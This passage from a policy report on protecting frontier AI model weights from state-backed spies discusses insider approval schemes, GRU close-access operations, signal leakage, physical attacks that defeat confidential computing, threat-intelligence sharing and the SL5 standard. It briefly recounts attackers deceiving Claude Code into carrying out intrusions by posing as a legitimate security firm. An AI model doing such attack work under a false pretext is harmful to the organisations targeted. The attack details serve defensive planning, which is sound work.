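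US law generally bars employers from rejecting refugees, and many permanent residents, because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. An agency that fills in the blank in 03.09.04E therefore gives its contractor a legal justification, but an AI developer that adopts SP 800-172 voluntarily and fills in the blank itself probably has none. Suspicion can also do damage without a formal rule. Scientists of Chinese descent complained for years that the Justice Department's China Initiative treated them as suspects, and the department ended it in 2022.

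A citizenship rule for a whole company seems to do more harm than good. A rule for the few dozen people who could copy an unreleased model is easier to defend, at least where a government contract requires it. But if the concern is coercion, the company would do better to ask everyone in that group, including citizens, about relatives and obligations abroad, and to offer help to anyone who could be pressured through them. Reducing the number of people who can copy the model protects against every kind of insider without discriminating against anyone.

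### What a second approval changes

Dual authorization (3.1.1e), which CMMC Level 3 omits, is the only one of the three 2021 requirements that can work when nobody knows who the insider is. SP 800-172 gives changing selected system components and running privileged commands, which ordinary users can't run, as examples of operations that should need approval from two people. Both people should have the expertise to judge whether a change is correct, and both are accountable for it.

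Copying a file you are allowed to open fits neither example. Ding pasted text into a notes program, which needed no privileged command. A developer that wants dual authorization to protect its weights has to treat copying them as a sensitive operation and block every way of copying them that doesn't require approval.

The draft of Revision 3 makes this easier by adding a blank where the agency can list the actions that need two people. It also has four further dual authorization requirements, for changing systems, moving or deleting audit records, wiping storage media and deleting backups. These mostly hinder sabotage and cover-ups. The one on audit records would at least stop a thief from erasing the evidence without a second person's approval.

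How much a second approval helps depends on how compromises arise. Suppose 500 people can reach the weights, and each independently has a 0.2% chance per year of coming under a hostile state's control. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is then 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 0.2% is an assumption, because nobody has published a real rate. At 0.02%, the chance would be about 9.5%.

If the compromises are independent and last the whole year, the chance that a state controls enough people to copy the weights is:

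| What copying the weights requires | 500 people with access | 50 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 63% | 9.5% |
| Any two people | 26% | 0.5% |
| Both members of a fixed pair | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If any two of 500 people can approve each other's requests, there is still a fair chance that two of them are compromised. Cutting the group to 50 reduces the risk more than requiring a second approval does, and doing both reduces it by a factor of more than 100.

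Fixed pairs look excellent in the table only because the figures assume independence. An intelligence service that controls one member of a pair knows whom it needs next, and its recruit can describe that person's debts, grievances and family. If the service always goes after the partner and succeeds half the time, the yearly chance that at least one of 250 pairs is compromised rises from 0.1% to 39%. If it succeeds one time in ten, the chance is still 9.5%. If it always succeeds, the chance is 63% again, and the second approval only makes the operation slower and more expensive.

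The second person can help an insider without being a spy. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance so that he seemed to be at work. People who do favors like that may also approve a request without reading it. Ross and Pillitteri add that dual authorization reduces the risk from outsiders who have stolen credentials. That is true if the outsiders have stolen only one set, but the software checks accounts rather than people, so an intruder who controls both accounts can approve the request alone.

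Both editions suggest rotating the duty among different people to reduce collusion. Rotation is slightly worse than fixed pairs against independent compromises, because it gives two spies who don't know about each other more chances to be paired. It is much better against a state that recruits deliberately, provided that the system picks the second approver at random and the requester can't cancel and try again. If that state had five recruits among 500 people, a request from one of them would then have a 0.8% chance of going to another recruit and a 99.2% chance of going to an honest colleague, who would see somebody trying to copy the weights.

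## Operations carried out near or inside the building

An intelligence service with no recruit inside a company can send its own officers to work from the street, or get someone into the building for a few minutes. Specialists call this close access. NIST's definition of the APT covers close access because it includes physical attack. The two best-documented recent cases involve Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU.

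### A car beside the chemical weapons watchdog

In April 2018, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague was running tests connected with the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. Four GRU officers, two of them hackers and two supporting them, flew in on diplomatic passports, rented a car and parked it at the hotel next door. According to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*, the trunk faced the OPCW and held equipment for intercepting its Wi-Fi traffic and login codes. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), an analysis on a specialist blog, adds that one officer's backpack contained a device costing about $100 that imitates a Wi-Fi network so people connect to it by mistake.

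The Dutch military intelligence service stopped the operation on 13 April with British help, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that a Dutch official said the team had not breached the OPCW's security. Dutch officers had been watching the men since they scouted the area. The blog cites a Dutch newspaper's suggestion that a GRU officer at the Russian embassy exposed the team by constantly calling Moscow. A private company has no way to discover such a team and would have to hope its government did.

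The GRU had more success on earlier trips. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that officers in Rio de Janeiro captured an Olympic official's login in August 2016 and used it to reach athletes' medical information. It also alleges that a month later, two of the men from The Hague broke into the Wi-Fi of a Swiss hotel hosting an anti-doping conference and compromised a Canadian official's laptop, and that colleagues used the stolen login to enter the official's network in Canada. No court has tested these charges, but equipment the Dutch seized had a record of connecting to that hotel's network on the same dates.

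The department says the GRU sent these teams when remote hacking failed, or when the accounts it had captured didn't have access to the information it wanted. Good online defenses may therefore make an in-person operation more likely. The operation also need not take place at the company's building, since an AI researcher is much easier to approach at a conference hotel than in a guarded office.

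The operation in The Hague was small enough for RAND's OC3, which allows ten people and $1 million. However, the officers had diplomatic passports, and RAND assumes legal cover only from OC4 upward. The Dutch caught the officers and put them on a plane to Moscow. The blog reasonably infers from the men's carelessness that the GRU had not considered the trip very risky. A month later, the GRU sent phishing emails to the OPCW.

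### Reaching the target through its neighbors

By 2022, Russian hackers had found a way to get the same advantages as the parked car without sending anyone to the site. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) summarizes an investigation by the security company Volexity at an unnamed organization in Washington, D.C. Volexity attributed the attack to Fancy Bear, which Western governments identify with the GRU unit that employed the two hackers in The Hague.

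The attackers first guessed the passwords of three employees. They couldn't use the passwords over the internet because the organization's public services also required a second proof of identity. Its office Wi-Fi required only a password, but the attackers were thousands of miles away. So they broke into other organizations near the office and found a computer there that had both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They used that computer remotely to join the target's Wi-Fi.

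Volexity first noticed unusual activity on its client's network in February 2022, according to CyberInsider. During the month-and-a-half investigation, the attackers seemed to have left, but they came back through the guest Wi-Fi. The organization thought this network was completely separate from the one that held its valuable data, but one machine was reachable from both. Volexity concluded that the attackers wanted information about projects related to Ukraine and that they regained access to it. The public account doesn't include how much they copied. Volexity could name the group confidently only after Microsoft published details of one of the group's tools in April 2024.

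This account comes from one company and an anonymous victim, but it matches Microsoft's separate findings, which makes the attribution fairly strong. In remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, Volexity called the method effectively a close-access operation in which nobody risks arrest. A state can therefore repeat it more freely than the operation in The Hague.

Ordinary requirements would have helped a lot. The SP 800-171 baseline calls for multifactor login to networks, and a contractor that applied this rule to its Wi-Fi would have blocked the first entry. The second entry succeeded because two networks were not properly isolated. Requirement 03.12.04E in the Revision 3 draft calls for authorizing and documenting internal connections and regularly reviewing whether each is still needed. Such a review might have found the machine connected to both networks. But a contract with the target would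 not have required its neighbors to secure their computers.

### Reading signals that leak from equipment

An attacker can also collect information without connecting to anything. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves that vary with the data it is handling, and some of them travel through walls or along power lines. The US government calls both this problem and the protection against it TEMPEST.

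According to *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, a declassified NSA history, a researcher at Bell Laboratories noticed by chance during the Second World War that an oscilloscope across the laboratory jumped whenever an encryption machine operated. The military doubted that this mattered. Bell's engineers then set up in a building about 80 feet from a military code room in New York and recorded the room's signals for an hour. Within three or four hours, they had recovered about 75% of the text being encrypted there.

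Academic researchers have since obtained several kinds of secret:

| Study | What the researchers obtained | From where |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn (2004), *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* | Readable text from a laptop screen | 10 meters away, through three plasterboard walls |
| Genkin and colleagues (2016), *ECDH Key-Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Electromagnetic Attacks on PCs* | A laptop's encryption key, within seconds | The next room |
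| Fernández and colleagues (2024), *Deep-TEMPEST* | Text from the signal in a monitor cable, with roughly 30% of characters wrong | Nearby, using AI to clean up the image |
| Horváth and colleagues (2025), *BarraCUDA* | The weights of small neural networks | A probe held close to the chip |

The last result is the most relevant to AI developers, but it falls far short of stealing a frontier model. Horváth and colleagues attacked small image-recognition networks on Nvidia boards designed for devices such as robots. A frontier model has far more weights, spread over many chips that sit among thousands of similar ones, and nobody has publicly shown that the same method works on such a model.

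Leaked signals are more useful for stealing small amounts of information. A decryption key would be enough if the thief could also get the encrypted weights, and a research plan on somebody's screen might be enough by itself. The most exposed place is therefore probably the office, where people read and type secrets near an outside wall, rather than the server hall. RAND's experts disagree about whether shielding is worth its cost, but shielding a few rooms for the most sensitive work is far cheaper than shielding a data center and would protect much of what an attacker could realistically capture this way.

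The victim may never learn of the theft, because listening leaves no trace in any log. Somebody has to find the antenna or hear about it from an informant, so the public evidence comes mostly from experiments.

### Attacks on protected computing

AI developers often run models in buildings they don't own, and several hope the chips themselves can protect the weights there. In 2024 OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach a GPU whose identity has been verified. Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell a form of this protection, called confidential computing.

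A protected processor encrypts the data it writes to the server's main memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the people who run the data center should be unable to read that data. The processor also signs an attestation of the hardware and software that is running. The developer checks the signature before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three ways to defeat this with physical access to the connections between the processor and its memory:

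| Study | Type of memory | Cost of the equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Meulemeester and colleagues, *Battering RAM* | DDR4 | About $50 | Read protected data on Intel servers and undermined attestation on AMD ones |
| Seto and colleagues, *WireTap* | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| Chuang and colleagues, *TEE.fail* | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD servers, and got around Nvidia's protection for GPUs |

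Each attack required someone to open the server and fit a small device. The researchers also assumed that the attacker controlled the server's main software, as a data center operator or a corrupt administrator might. The attacks exploited the memory encryption in these processors, which always scrambles the same data at the same address in the same way. This shortcut makes the encryption fast enough for large servers.

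The attestation keys are the more serious loss. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the developer may then send it the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker can take the attestation key from any genuine server, including one bought secondhand, and doesn't need one from the developer's own data center. A developer can reduce this danger by accepting attestations only from machines whose location it has checked.

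A device fitted to the main memory has less direct access to a model running on GPUs. A large GPU's memory is inside the same package as its processor, so there is no socket where an attacker could fit a device. But data passes through the server's main memory on its way to the GPU, and the developer relies on the server's attestation as well as the GPU's. Chuang and colleagues attacked the server's side and didn't need to open the GPU.

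Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it did not plan to fix *TEE.fail*, and Nvidia pointed to physical security as part of the answer. Confidential computing remains useful against remote hackers and administrators who never touch the hardware. But the chipmakers assume that someone controls the building, and developers turn to confidential computing largely because they can't do so themselves.

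The equipment would fit the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest attacker, but reaching the server is the hard part. RAND's experts gave OC3 and OC4 attackers roughly even odds of getting direct access to sensitive machines. Those odds matter more now that researchers have shown how little money an attacker needs to exploit a short visit.

### What the physical requirements cover

Contractors' physical security requirements come almost entirely from the baseline, SP 800-171. The version the Pentagon enforces has six. Contractors must limit access to authorized people, protect and monitor the facility, escort visitors, keep logs of who enters, manage keys and locks, and protect information at other work sites such as employees' homes. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, a copy of the requirements with NIST's commentary, suggests guards, sensors or cameras for monitoring. It also mentions protecting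 cables, partly to prevent eavesdropping on unencrypted data. Revision 3 adds regular reviews of the access list and entry logs, according to CSF Tools' *03.10*.

These rules are sensible for keeping strangers out, but they would not have affected the car in The Hague, which stayed in a hotel parking lot, and they would not stop a technician with a valid badge from opening a server. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 adds no physical requirements, so a contractor at CMMC Level 3 has to meet only these six.

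The September 2025 draft of SP 800-172 Revision 3 adds two requirements. One of them, 03.10.01E, requires a contractor to monitor access to the facility with intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment, such as motion sensors, broken-glass sensors and cameras. The draft classifies this requirement as a way of exposing intruders, so it depends on guards who respond in time. It still improves on the baseline, which lets a contractor choose how to monitor its building.

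The other addition, 03.10.02E, controls equipment entering and leaving the building, but only the types of system component that the agency lists. If the agency lists only servers and drives, the requirement doesn't cover a small circuit board in a repair worker's pocket. It also doesn't cover a recorder like the one at OpenAI, because the recorder isn't a component of the company's systems.

The draft has no requirement based on PE-19, NIST's control for signal leakage. Federal agencies don't apply PE-19 to their own systems by default either, so its absence is understandable for most contractors. NIST did not list physical protection among the main changes in the final edition of May 2026, so an agency concerned about signal leakage should check whether the final text covers it before relying on the standard. The draft also leaves out several stronger access control measures that appear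 in a copy of an older catalogue on STIG Viewer: searches at exits, round-the-clock guards or alarms at every entrance, locked casings for equipment, and tamper detection on selected hardware.

The rules for US classified facilities go much further. Intelligence Community Directive 705, the intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive information, covers the construction of walls and doors, soundproofing, alarms, and restrictions on phones and other portable devices. A specialist also reviews the risk from leaking signals and decides whether the room needs shielding. STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2025) reproduces a Defense Department rule that calls for protecting every component of the alarm and entry-control systems in rooms connected to the Pentagon's Secret-level network. The NIST draft asks for alarms but not for protecting their components,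 so a system could comply even if an intruder could disable the alarm from an unlocked wiring box.

An AI developer in a leased data center can copy some of these measures, depending on what it leases:

| Measure | A separate hall that only the developer uses | Servers rented from a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms, cameras and guards | Can install and staff its own, if the lease allows | Depends on the cloud company |
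| Locked cabinets that report when someone opens them | Can install | Must negotiate |
| Escorts for repair staff and searches at exits | Can require inside the hall | Must negotiate, and may struggle to check |
| No phones or recorders | Can enforce inside the hall | Must negotiate |
| Shielding against leaking signals | Possible, but much easier before the servers arrive | Impractical |
| Control over neighbors and the street | None | None |

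The first four measures are worth adopting in a leased hall because they target a step that all the 2025 attacks require, opening a server. Full shielding and soundproofing are harder to justify there than in a research office. In either kind of facility, the developer can also watch for machines that go offline without explanation. An attacker normally has to switch a server off to fit a device to its memory, so a server that returns from an unexplained outage should get no weights until somebody has looked inside it.

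## Threat intelligence and threat hunting that rely on government information

The Dutch stopped the GRU team in The Hague because intelligence officers were already watching it. NIST tried to give contractors some of the same advantage through three requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172, which have them use knowledge of what attackers are doing to plan defenses and search their systems. The US government has much of the best information about foreign intelligence services and shares it most readily with defense contractors. An AI developer without a defense contract gets less of this information, and there may be none to share about an operation against a single target.

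### How the three requirements fit together

Under requirement 3.11.1e, a contractor must use threat intelligence in its risk assessments to guide its system design, choice of security products and monitoring. For example, a company might replace its remote-access gateway after learning that a foreign group keeps breaking into that brand.

Requirement 3.14.6e concerns more specific information, namely threat indicators, which the contractor must obtain from outside organizations and use to detect intrusions. These include indicators of compromise, which are traces that an intrusion leaves behind, such as a malicious file or a connection to a server the attacker controls. Detection software can look for these traces automatically.

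Under 3.11.2e, the contractor's staff search for intruders that security software missed. NIST SP 800-172 notes that the staff can share what they find with other companies and the government, so one victim's discovery can protect others.

The agency decides which sources of intelligence and indicators the contractor must use. SP 800-172 suggests several, including the Pentagon's information-sharing program for its contractors. It also says that "qualified" organizations can get unclassified indicators based on classified information, but doesn't explain who qualifies.

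CMMC Level 3 includes all three requirements. The Pentagon requires contractors to use, at minimum, threat intelligence from open or commercial sources, plus any the Pentagon provides. A contractor that receives none from the Pentagon can therefore comply with a commercial subscription alone.

Level 3 contractors must hunt for threats on an "on-going aperiodic basis" or when there are signs of trouble. Under guidance from ND-ISAC, a group through which defense contractors share threat information, automated collection and alerts run all the time, while people hunt as needed or as planned, without a regular pattern. Irregular timing makes sense because an intruder could pause its activity during a predictable hunt, such as one held every March. But the rule sets no minimum frequency, so a contractor could hunt very rarely.

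For help with 3.14.6e, ND-ISAC points contractors to the Hunting Maturity Model, which grades hunting teams from 0 to 4. A level 1 team searches for indicators supplied by others, so it can find an attacker who reuses known tools but would probably miss a state that uses new ones. A level 3 team creates its own ways of analyzing the company's data.

### What Revision 3 adds

The September 2025 draft turns 3.11.1e into a "threat awareness program" with a way to share intelligence between organizations. Ross and Pillitteri also add three related requirements:

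- 03.11.08E: keep track of the current threat environment, so that the company can, for instance, demand stronger login checks when the threat rises
- 03.11.09E: collect indicators from sources the agency names and distribute them to the staff who need them
- 03.11.12E: automate the sharing of threat intelligence

Automating the sharing of threat indicators helps because an attacker can hit many companies before an analyst reads an emailed warning and types the details into a detection system. But automation only speeds up the sharing of indicators that somebody already has.

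The draft's hunting requirement no longer lets the agency limit hunting to particular systems, which is an improvement because intruders often start on unimportant systems. But the new 3.11.1e drops the explicit duty to use intelligence when designing systems and choosing products. That duty was arguably the most useful part of the requirement for an AI developer, since it is much easier to isolate model weights when building a data center than after learning that a spy is inside.

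Ross and Pillitteri also warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to retrain a machine-learning detector to treat malicious activity as harmless, so people need to watch its output.

NIST did not mention threat intelligence in its list of main changes in the final edition, but *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* lists threat detection among the subjects with new material. Most of these additions probably remain in the final edition. None gives a company a right to government intelligence, and NIST has no power to grant one.

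### Who can get government information

The main channels differ a good deal in whom they serve:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it mainly provides |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's Defense Industrial Base cybersecurity program | Contractors whose systems handle the department's CUI | Indicators and malware analysis |
| The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Companies with a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or with access to its nonpublic information | Free blocking of malicious web domains, scans of internet-facing systems, NSA threat intelligence |
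| CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing | Any organization that accepts the terms | Unclassified indicators that software can read |
| NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI developers that agree to have their models tested | Findings about what the models can do |
| Gold Eagle, a White House clearinghouse | AI developers, software organizations and providers of essential services | Reports of software flaws |

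Until 2024, the Defense Industrial Base program accepted only contractors with security clearances. The Pentagon then opened it to tens of thousands of others, though a company still needs a clearance to receive classified information.

Some AI developers can use the defense channels. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI. These contracts would have made the companies eligible for the NSA's services. But a company that loses its contract may also lose this access, even though foreign spies remain just as interested in its models. A startup with a valuable model but no government customers may never have had access.

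The NSA also set up an AI Security Center in 2023, which works with developers and publishes guidance on protecting AI systems. Outsiders don't know what the center tells individual companies privately, so a developer may be better informed than its contracts suggest.

NIST works with developers to test AI models for national security risks. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a group now under CAISI brings together experts from the NSA, the Defense Department and other agencies for this testing. The tests might show that a model can write exploits, but they won't uncover foreign intelligence operations against the developer, such as a foreign service renting the office next door.

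CISA's channels are open to more companies. Its playbook for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems (CISA, 2025) explains what the agency does with the reports it receives. CISA's *Final Procedures Related to the Receipt of Cyber Threat Indicators* (2023) explains that its automated service uses two common standards, one for describing an indicator and one for transmitting it. However, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the service had fallen by more than 90% in two years.

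### The AI sharing center and Gold Eagle

The 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing center for AI security, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such center for a technology rather than an industry, and would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government. It could give developers without defense contracts much of the threat information they lack. But in February, a senior CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

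The White House launched Gold Eagle in July 2026. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its purpose as sharing the flaws that advanced AI systems find and coordinating the response. Gold Eagle can't order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), and at launch the administration had not said which agency would run it or how it would protect sensitive data. The lack of detail on data protection is worrying because a list of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

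In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organizations decide which flaws to deal with first. This would help a developer keep its software up to date. It doesn't replace knowing who is targeting the company, which requirements 3.11.1e and 3.14.6e depend on.

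### A law with six days left

Companies are more willing to report attacks if their reports can't be used against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits their liability for sharing, exempts the information from public-records requests and preserves legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

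The law expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but it expired again for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*). On 3 February the president signed an extension to the end of September, which *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes as retroactive to the first lapse. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), so on 5 December 2026 the law had six days left.

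Business groups want Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law in the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

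A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, but it gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise waiting. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), however, argues that the antitrust obstacles are a myth and that the real problem is government clearinghouses that don't provide useful information in time. The decline of CISA's automated service supports the point about clearinghouses. But liability and disclosure are separate worries, and a victim may have only a few days in which a warning would still help others.

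### SolarWinds

Even good threat intelligence can do little against a new method, as Russian intelligence officers showed in 2020. They broke into the systems that SolarWinds, an American company, used to build its Orion network-management software, and hid malware in updates that customers started receiving in March. Up to 18,000 organizations installed the updates. The attackers then went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

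The victims included Microsoft and the Department of Homeland Security, which are among the world's best-informed organizations about hacking. The department's system for detecting intrusions into civilian agencies mainly looked for known threats, and the updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature.

FireEye, a private security company, uncovered the operation that December while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. According to its executives, staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to approve an employee's logins. They called the employee, who knew nothing about it. They traced the intrusion to Orion without any indicator from outside the company.

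Other organizations had noticed parts of the operation earlier. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the Justice Department saw strange traffic from an Orion server in May 2020 and called in outside experts, but nobody recognized what they were looking at. More sharing might have connected such clues months sooner. Once FireEye published its findings, thousands of organizations could check their own systems within days, which is what 3.14.6e is for, but by then the attackers had been inside some networks for most of a year.

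### The 2023 theft of officials' email

In May 2023, a China-based group started reading email in accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organizations. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had a Microsoft signing key that let it forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so it didn't need anyone's password.

The State Department was the first to notice the suspicious activity, on 15 June. A federal review board later reported that the department's security team had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which analyzed mailbox access records. The activity could have been innocent, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and called Microsoft the next day.

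The alert relied on a log that Microsoft then included only in a more expensive license. A victim with the cheaper license could have had excellent intelligence about Chinese hackers and still not have seen them in its own records. Requirement 3.11.2e doesn't specify what records threat hunters need. After criticism, Microsoft made more logs available at no extra charge.

The State Department team found a previously unknown attack with a method closest to enhanced requirement 3.14.2e, monitoring for anomalous behavior. The Pentagon's CMMC Level 3 omits that requirement, though it does require contractors to look for traces of known attacks.

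### When nobody else has seen the attack

Indicators also vary in how long they stay useful. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) uses a "pyramid of pain" to rank them by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A file's digital fingerprint is at the bottom, because changing a single character in the file produces a new fingerprint. Server addresses are slightly harder to change, and an attacker's tools and habits are harder still. Automated sharing works best for the indicators near the bottom, which attackers can change most easily.

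A state that attacks many organizations with the same tool risks having one of them expose it. Suppose each victim independently has a 2% chance of discovering the tool and sharing an indicator in time to help a given developer. The chance that at least one does so is about 87% with 100 other victims and 18% with ten. An intelligence service that wants one company's model weights badly enough can build a tool just for that company, leaving no other victims to share indicators.

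Even in a campaign as large as SolarWinds, Microsoft found that the attackers had prepared a separate version of their later-stage malware for each machine and had avoided reusing file names or server addresses. An indicator from one victim's machine was therefore of little use for detecting the attackers on another's.

The government can spy on attackers, so some of its intelligence doesn't depend on earlier victims. The NSA might learn that a foreign service is preparing a tool before the service has used it. This is the intelligence an AI developer most needs, but sharing it could reveal how the NSA got it. ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ's *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016) sets out separate procedures for classified, declassified and unclassified indicators. By the time an indicator reaches a company without clearances, it may be only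 a server address, with no indication that the attackers using it want model weights. A few cleared employees could learn more, but a government agency usually has to sponsor their clearances.

A developer can make up for some of this by hunting for unusual behavior around the weights. Only a few programs need to read the complete files, so an alert when any other program reads them would catch even a tool nobody has seen before. The alert would miss an attacker who takes over an approved program or can switch the alert off. Hunting this way is still a better use of a team's time than checking for signs of a long list of intruders seen at other companies.

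### What AI developers see for themselves

AI developers also have a source of intelligence that most defense contractors lack, because some attackers use the developers' models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for four to six important decisions per campaign.

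Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned the accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities, so in this case the information went from a private company to the government. Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions and choice of targets, which a victim usually has to reconstruct from partial evidence.

Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators, so other companies couldn't check whether they had been targeted. The complaint was fair, but the attackers mostly used common open-source tools, so many indicators would have been hard to tell apart from ordinary security testing.

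This kind of intelligence also helps a developer's own security team. A group that asks a model to research a particular cloud system may be planning to attack a company that uses that system, possibly the developer itself. But the developer can see only customers of its own service. A leading intelligence agency can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and would have good reason to do so before attacking an AI company.

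## The SL5 standard, written for the most capable states

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) specifies at the outset how strong an attacker defenders must be able to stop, which NIST never did for contractors. The attacker operates at OC5, the top of the RAND scale that gave the standard its name, and has about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025. About 100 technical specialists from AI developers, government and data center companies contribute to the project, and a group of executives advises it. The standard's acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security, a deputy head at Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though this doesn't mean they endorse all of it. The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and nobody is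 obliged to follow it.

The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, ordering chips with new security features and setting up a vetting program. It leaves out most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which SL5 also needs, so a company that implemented only version 0.1 would be badly protected.

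### One catalogue, two standards

Like SP 800-172, the SL5 standard builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. NIST rewrote the controls as requirements for contractors in SP 800-172, but Thiergart and colleagues wrote an overlay, which keeps the catalogue's text word for word, adds guidance, and fills in some of the values the catalogue leaves blank. They chose this format partly because many organizations with high security needs already use the catalogue.

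Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard has 43 controls. A comparison with the September 2025 draft of SP 800-172 Revision 3 shows that nine of them, including dual authorization, equipment inspection and component isolation, also underlie requirements in that draft. The other 34 include tamper protection and protection against signal leakage, both of which the NIST draft leaves out.

The two standards also protect different things. The SL5 standard protects "covered models", the models a developer decides need SL5, along with the research behind them and their inputs and outputs. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose best models are worth more for internal research than for sale. Covered models therefore run on the "SL5 Network", which has no connection to the internet. The network contains smaller "Weight Enclaves", the only places where systems can use the weights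 directly.

This design can't serve a model to the public. RAND thought the hardest part of SL5 was protecting a model in commercial use, and version 0.1 avoids the problem by assuming that the model most worth stealing is an internal one. That assumption may be right for a developer whose internal models are far ahead of its products. But if the developer later sells a covered model, it has to move a copy to less secure machines.

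### Altered hardware

The supply-chain requirements in SP 800-172 mostly help a company check whether the equipment it receives is what it ordered. The SL5 standard also calls for AI chips that protect their data from the rest of the server. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally, then encrypts the results before the server can read them. The chip controls access to its own memory, and even somebody with full control of the server can't override those controls. It also encrypts whatever it sends to other AI chips.

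With the chip design, an implant that a state hid in a server's network card or management controller would capture only encrypted data. The design would also help against the attacks on protected computing that researchers published in 2025, which exploited the server's main memory.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who modifies an AI chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. They want chipmakers to use anti-tamper techniques throughout design and production, and developers to test a sample of chips before accepting delivery. The tests check that the security features work, so they would be more likely to catch a flawed design than a single altered chip. The standard doesn't specify the sample size.

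The SL5 standard goes further than NIST's draft in explicitly calling for inspection of critical hardware before its first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

Developers can't yet buy chips with all these features. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks. A chipmaker has to include the features before it sends a design to the factory, so a developer needs to negotiate years ahead and be a large enough customer to influence the design.

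### Zero-days

To defend against an attacker with many zero-days, the SL5 standard relies on hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. RAND's SL4 includes a similar limit, but SP 800-172 has no equivalent. The limit should hold even if the attacker controls every computer in the enclave undetected.

The standard gives no figure for the limit, and it may be hard to find one that suits automated research. If a developer wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least ten years, the enclave can send out only about 3 kilobytes a second. That is enough for the text of 16 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens (word fragments) a second. If the enclave had to send out the text of 10,000 agents, each writing at the same speed, a thief using that capacity could remove the model in less than six days.

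Thiergart and colleagues recognize that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or having the covered model send out only research plans for weaker models outside to carry out. Either would help a lot, but a developer would need to test it on real research to learn how much useful work gets through.

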